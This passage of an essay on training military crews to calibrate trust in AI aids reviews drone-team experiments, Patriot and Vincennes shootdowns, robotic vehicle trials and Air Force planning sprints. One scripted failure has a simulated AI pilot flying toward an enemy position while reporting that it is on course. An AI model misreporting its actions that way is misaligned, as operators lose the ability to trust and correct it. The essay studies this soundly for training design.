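- **Calibration training** warned participants that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and needed persistence. In the practice mission, it answered a message late, and a researcher told participants to send the message again because the pilot might be malfunctioning.
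- **Control training** covered only the controls, the roles and the basic steps for taking a photograph.

The teams then flew five missions of 40 minutes each. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. In some failures, the pilot kept asking for information it already had, flew at the wrong speed and altitude or, in a simulated cyberattack, headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. In others, the equipment failed, with blank screens, missing flight data or a broken message link.

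The table compares each kind of training with the control training.

| Measure | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better (p = 0.024) | No clear difference |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Photographing targets efficiently | Better (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.17) |
| Information sent for each request made | More (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.52) |
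| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No clear difference (p = 0.16) | Higher (p = 0.002) |
| Eight-question trust questionnaire | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only coordination training improved performance, and it helped with the pilot's failures. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that it would help with equipment failures and that calibration training would help with the pilot's. Their explanation is that a confused pilot mainly needed someone to keep sending accurate information, which the coordination teams had practised. When a link broke, the photographer had to improvise by sending messages through the navigator, but the training had covered only the normal routine. Interrupting that routine during practice might teach crews to improvise, as it had in an earlier experiment with all-human teams.

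The p-values make the performance results look more certain than they are. The analysis counted only three failures by the pilot for each team, or 30 per group. The efficiency test treated hundreds of individual targets as separate evidence, although training differed only by team and there were only 30 teams.

Calibration training affected trust but not performance. Teams that had it trusted the pilot about as much after the last mission as after the first, and ended with more trust than either of the other groups. It is unclear whether that trust was better calibrated, because every group saw the same scripted failures and the questions did not cover how often participants expected the pilot to be wrong. The warning may have made people more forgiving of the pilot without making them better at judging it. A commander choosing between the two courses by the final trust rating would have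 picked the one that did not help crews recover from failures.

Johnson and colleagues point out that trust could do little to improve performance here, because only the pilot could fly the drone. Participants had to work with it or give up. Well-calibrated trust is more useful to an operator who can reject a recommendation and choose another plan. The experiment also did not test participants' memory, attention or spatial ability, so it can't show who benefited most from either course.

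### Facts about the aid and practice in using it

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) also found that knowledge of an aid's limits changed trust more than performance. In this research for the Air Force, 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students, one drone was right 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before deciding, or accept the label without looking.

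Students who knew each drone's accuracy and learned after every answer whether they were right trusted the faulty drone less than the others, while students without this information trusted all four about equally. But the informed students' decisions were only slightly better. Knowing that a drone is right 70% of the time doesn't tell an operator which labels are wrong, and 2.5 seconds may be too short to find out. A warning that the drone confuses lorries with launchers in snow would give the operator a specific error to look for.

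Guided practice may help crews more than facts alone. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) taught people an unfamiliar logistics task with an AI partner. Those given early guidance on using the AI's help worked with it more robustly than those who learned at their own pace, and their teams tended to score higher.

*Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) examines whether people can efficiently learn general teamwork skills for working with AI agents. These skills would be more useful to a military service than knowledge of one aid's faults if they carried over to that aid's replacement. A test of such training should therefore pair trainees with an agent they have never used.

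Tucker (2026) writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. But comfort is a poor measure of whether the training works, since Johnson and colleagues' most trusting crews performed no better than the control group.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Investigators partly blamed operators' uncritical trust in automation for two incidents in which the US Patriot missile defence system shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first aircraft was a British Tornado. In the second incident, on 2 April, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes how the tactical director at battalion headquarters responded to the false alert by ordering the launchers to be made ready. Because the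 system was in automatic mode, it fired seconds later and killed the pilot.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, made the opposite error. The US Navy's investigation found that the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

Neither case is a pure example of its error. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data rather than considering good advice and rejecting it. The Patriot order was to ready the launchers, which then fired because the system was in automatic mode.

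| | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft | A ballistic missile that did not exist |
| What the crew did | Treated an airliner as an attacking fighter | Acted on a false alert |
| Stress | A gun battle with Iranian boats and a few minutes to decide | The threat of chemical attack on advancing troops |
| Procedure and training | Radio warnings that did not name the flight and brought no reply | Too little practice at telling hostile missiles and aircraft from friendly aircraft |
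| Design | Altitude shown as a number, so the crew had to compare readings to see a climb | An automatic mode in which a ready launcher would fire |

We cannot tell whether abler operators would have avoided these deaths. Ability may have mattered, since Patriot operators tend to be young and junior, and comparing altitudes under fire puts a load on working memory. But in each case stress, procedure and design affected the crew at the same time, and nobody can put a second crew with different abilities through the same event.

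The causes also depended on one another. Stress makes altitudes harder to remember, but a display with an arrow for "climbing" would have reduced the need to remember them. How much ability mattered therefore depended on the screen and the stress, so ability has no fixed share of the blame.

A single accident is weak evidence about a crew's ability, even if everything else is known. Suppose a weaker crew would make the fatal error in six out of ten such situations and a stronger crew in four out of ten. If both kinds of crew were equally common, one accident would raise the probability that the crew was the weaker kind only from 50% to 60%. Investigators seldom study crews that handle a similar situation correctly, so accident reports don't show how many weaker crews cope.

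An exercise can put many crews through the same situation and change one factor at a time. A useful check before fielding an aid is to give crews practice with its known failures, record both what they do and what they think, and compare operators by ability, then repeat all of this after each software update.

### Practice with known failures

Using a reliable system for years does not give operators practice at catching its errors. Konaev and colleagues describe a simulator study in which 25 pilots received a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine readings were normal. All of them shut the engine down. They also missed 55% of other automation failures, and the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice failures.

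Trainers can start with a list of errors that developers and earlier users have found. For the planning tool that overlooked clouds, they could mix several plans with that fault among sound ones and show the crew the right answer after each decision. The mistakes should be as hard to spot as real ones, because an obvious error, such as sending tanks on an air mission, would not teach the crew to check the forecast. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude's account of the same experiment, in which the errors were subtle, such as a poor match between a sensor and the weather.

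The practice set also needs good plans that look odd. If the only surprising plans crews see are mistakes, they may learn to reject anything surprising, replacing automation bias with algorithm aversion. Trainers should tell crews that errors are more common in practice than in service. Training should then end with a long session in which errors are rare, so that crews practise checking even when most plans are sound.

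### What crews do and what they say

The US Army's robotic combat vehicle experiment shows why testers need both kinds of record. In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, operated armed robotic vehicles from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) covers 12 soldiers, eight of whom formed the four robot crews. Each robot crew fired in seven engagements worth up to 100 points and needed 70 to qualify.

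The crews qualified in 23 of their 28 engagements. Three crews totalled between 600 and 689 points out of 700, while the least experienced crew scored 299. Even after substantial training, the soldiers were slow to take up the new technology and chose to do many tasks by hand. The scores therefore measure what the crews could do with the robotic vehicles rather than how well they used the automation.

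The trust ratings help explain the manual work. On a scale from 1 to 7, the soldiers who controlled the robots' movement rated the robots' trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and the gunners at 3.5. The soldiers described technical faults and doubts about safety, and the robots could travel only slowly in autonomous mode. The soldiers' low trust may have matched the unfinished machine's actual reliability, in which case training them to trust it more would have been the wrong remedy.

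The gunners also rated the robots' self-driving as poor, although they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners got this view from their crewmates. If so, two low ratings from one crew may reflect one person's experience, and a tester who counted them separately would overstate the problem. Testers could reduce this risk by asking each soldier what they had personally seen go wrong.

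Brewer and colleagues also analysed what crews said during four gunnery runs. Words about perception, such as "look" and "heard", made up 6% to 8% of the talk in most runs but about 4% in the lowest-scoring one. Crews that talk about what they see may find targets sooner, or crews that find more targets may have more to talk about. Four runs are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the count doesn't show whether the words were accurate. Testers could instead record how long a crew member who sees a fault takes to tell the others, which is closer to what training is meant to change.

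### Comparing operators by ability

None of the Army and Air Force experiments described here reported results by operator ability. Brewer and colleagues compared crews and roles, but their sample of 12 soldiers was too small for much further comparison.

The scale of later Army work is more promising. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes how researchers collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in tabletop sessions, mock battles, simulations and engineering tests. Researchers embedded with soldiers recorded problems during a live exercise, then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. Unlike a live exercise, a virtual copy can present a failure identically to every soldier. If all 80 took short ability tests and faced the same cases, the Army could detect a moderate link between ability and performance.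 If the soldiers were spread over different events, their results would be much harder to combine.

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) have concentrated on the software. Teams of developers get two weeks to build AI tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in simulated combat. The second sprint, in July and August 2025, compared crews with and without AI help in choosing a weapon for each target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Claude was less positive because some of the AI plans were not fully workable.

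AI tools can also produce more solutions than an operator has time to check. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, an operator would need two and a half hours to check the solutions to a single problem. The operator therefore has to rely on the software's ranking or check only a handful, and operators probably differ in how well they choose that handful.

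*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third sprint, in September 2025, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48% of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. This comparison favours the software because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. It also measures the plans the tool produced rather than the decisions of the people using it. Henley's evidence on trust consists of remarks from a few participants, including a lieutenant who was sceptical at first but came to trust the tool after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Henley does not report whether participants rejected bad plans more often than good ones.

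If 97% of the aid's plans are viable, an operator would have to review about 670 plans to see 20 bad ones. A two-week exercise will therefore not reveal who catches errors unless testers plant some.

The 2026 experiments were larger but no more informative about individual operators. In May, the Air Force linked tools from different companies so that one identified possible targets, another matched weapons to them and a third proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports faster decisions, though the data were still being analyzed. Linked tools also give operators more to check, because a plan from the third tool can look sensible but be wrong if the first tool mislabeled a target.

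In another sprint in July, a Space Force officer led a crew that worked alongside Air Force battle managers. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that the lead researcher thought the workload data supported the idea that air and space operators face similar demands. This comparison was between jobs rather than between people with stronger and weaker memory or attention.

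The Air Force could add the missing comparison at little extra cost, because its human performance researchers already collect data on workload and performance at these events. Participants could spend half an hour beforehand on tests of working memory, attention control and spatial ability, then judge the same set of planted errors with and without the aid. Comparing people in the same role with similar experience would avoid mistaking a novice crew's inexperience for low ability.

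### After each update

An update can fix the faults that crews have learned to look for and introduce others. It can also leave an old fault in place, and a changed test may miss it. The second DASH sprint exposed weather as a weakness, but the simulation in the third did not fully include weather, and staff announced effects such as airfield closures manually. The 97% figure is therefore not evidence that the later tools would handle clouds correctly. A repeat check should keep the old failure cases and add new ones.

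Christianson, Cooke and Herdt's *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming* (2023) uses the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, although the aircraft's software was not AI. Boeing added flight-control software to make the new aircraft handle like the older 737, which avoided extensive retraining for pilots. Faulty sensor readings caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed. Christianson and colleagues want militaries to phase AI in gradually and to train and monitor its operators continuously, as they already do with aircrew.

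Crews also need to be tested again when an update makes an aid better. Christianson and colleagues cite research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front. Similarly, an operator who hears that version 2 of an aid makes half as many mistakes may check its output half as often.

The invented results below show how an update could undo training for some operators more than others. The two groups are the same size, and each operator judges 20 wrong plans at each stage.

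| Average number of wrong plans accepted, out of 20 | Before practice | After practice | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher attention control | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Lower attention control | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| All operators | 8 | 3.5 | 8 |

Practice nearly closed the gap between operators with higher and lower attention control, perhaps because everyone had learned which faults to look for. After the update changed the faults, operators with higher attention control kept some of the benefit, while the others ended slightly worse than they began. The overall average returned to 8, so someone who looked only at the average might conclude that the training had worn off for everyone. The service would need to teach the new faults, and might also ask why operators with lower attention control relied so much on recognising the old ones.

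Testers should also count how many correct plans each group rejects. After a minor update, they could use a short set of recorded cases instead of a full exercise, and return to the simulator if either error rate rises or the update changes what the aid recommends.
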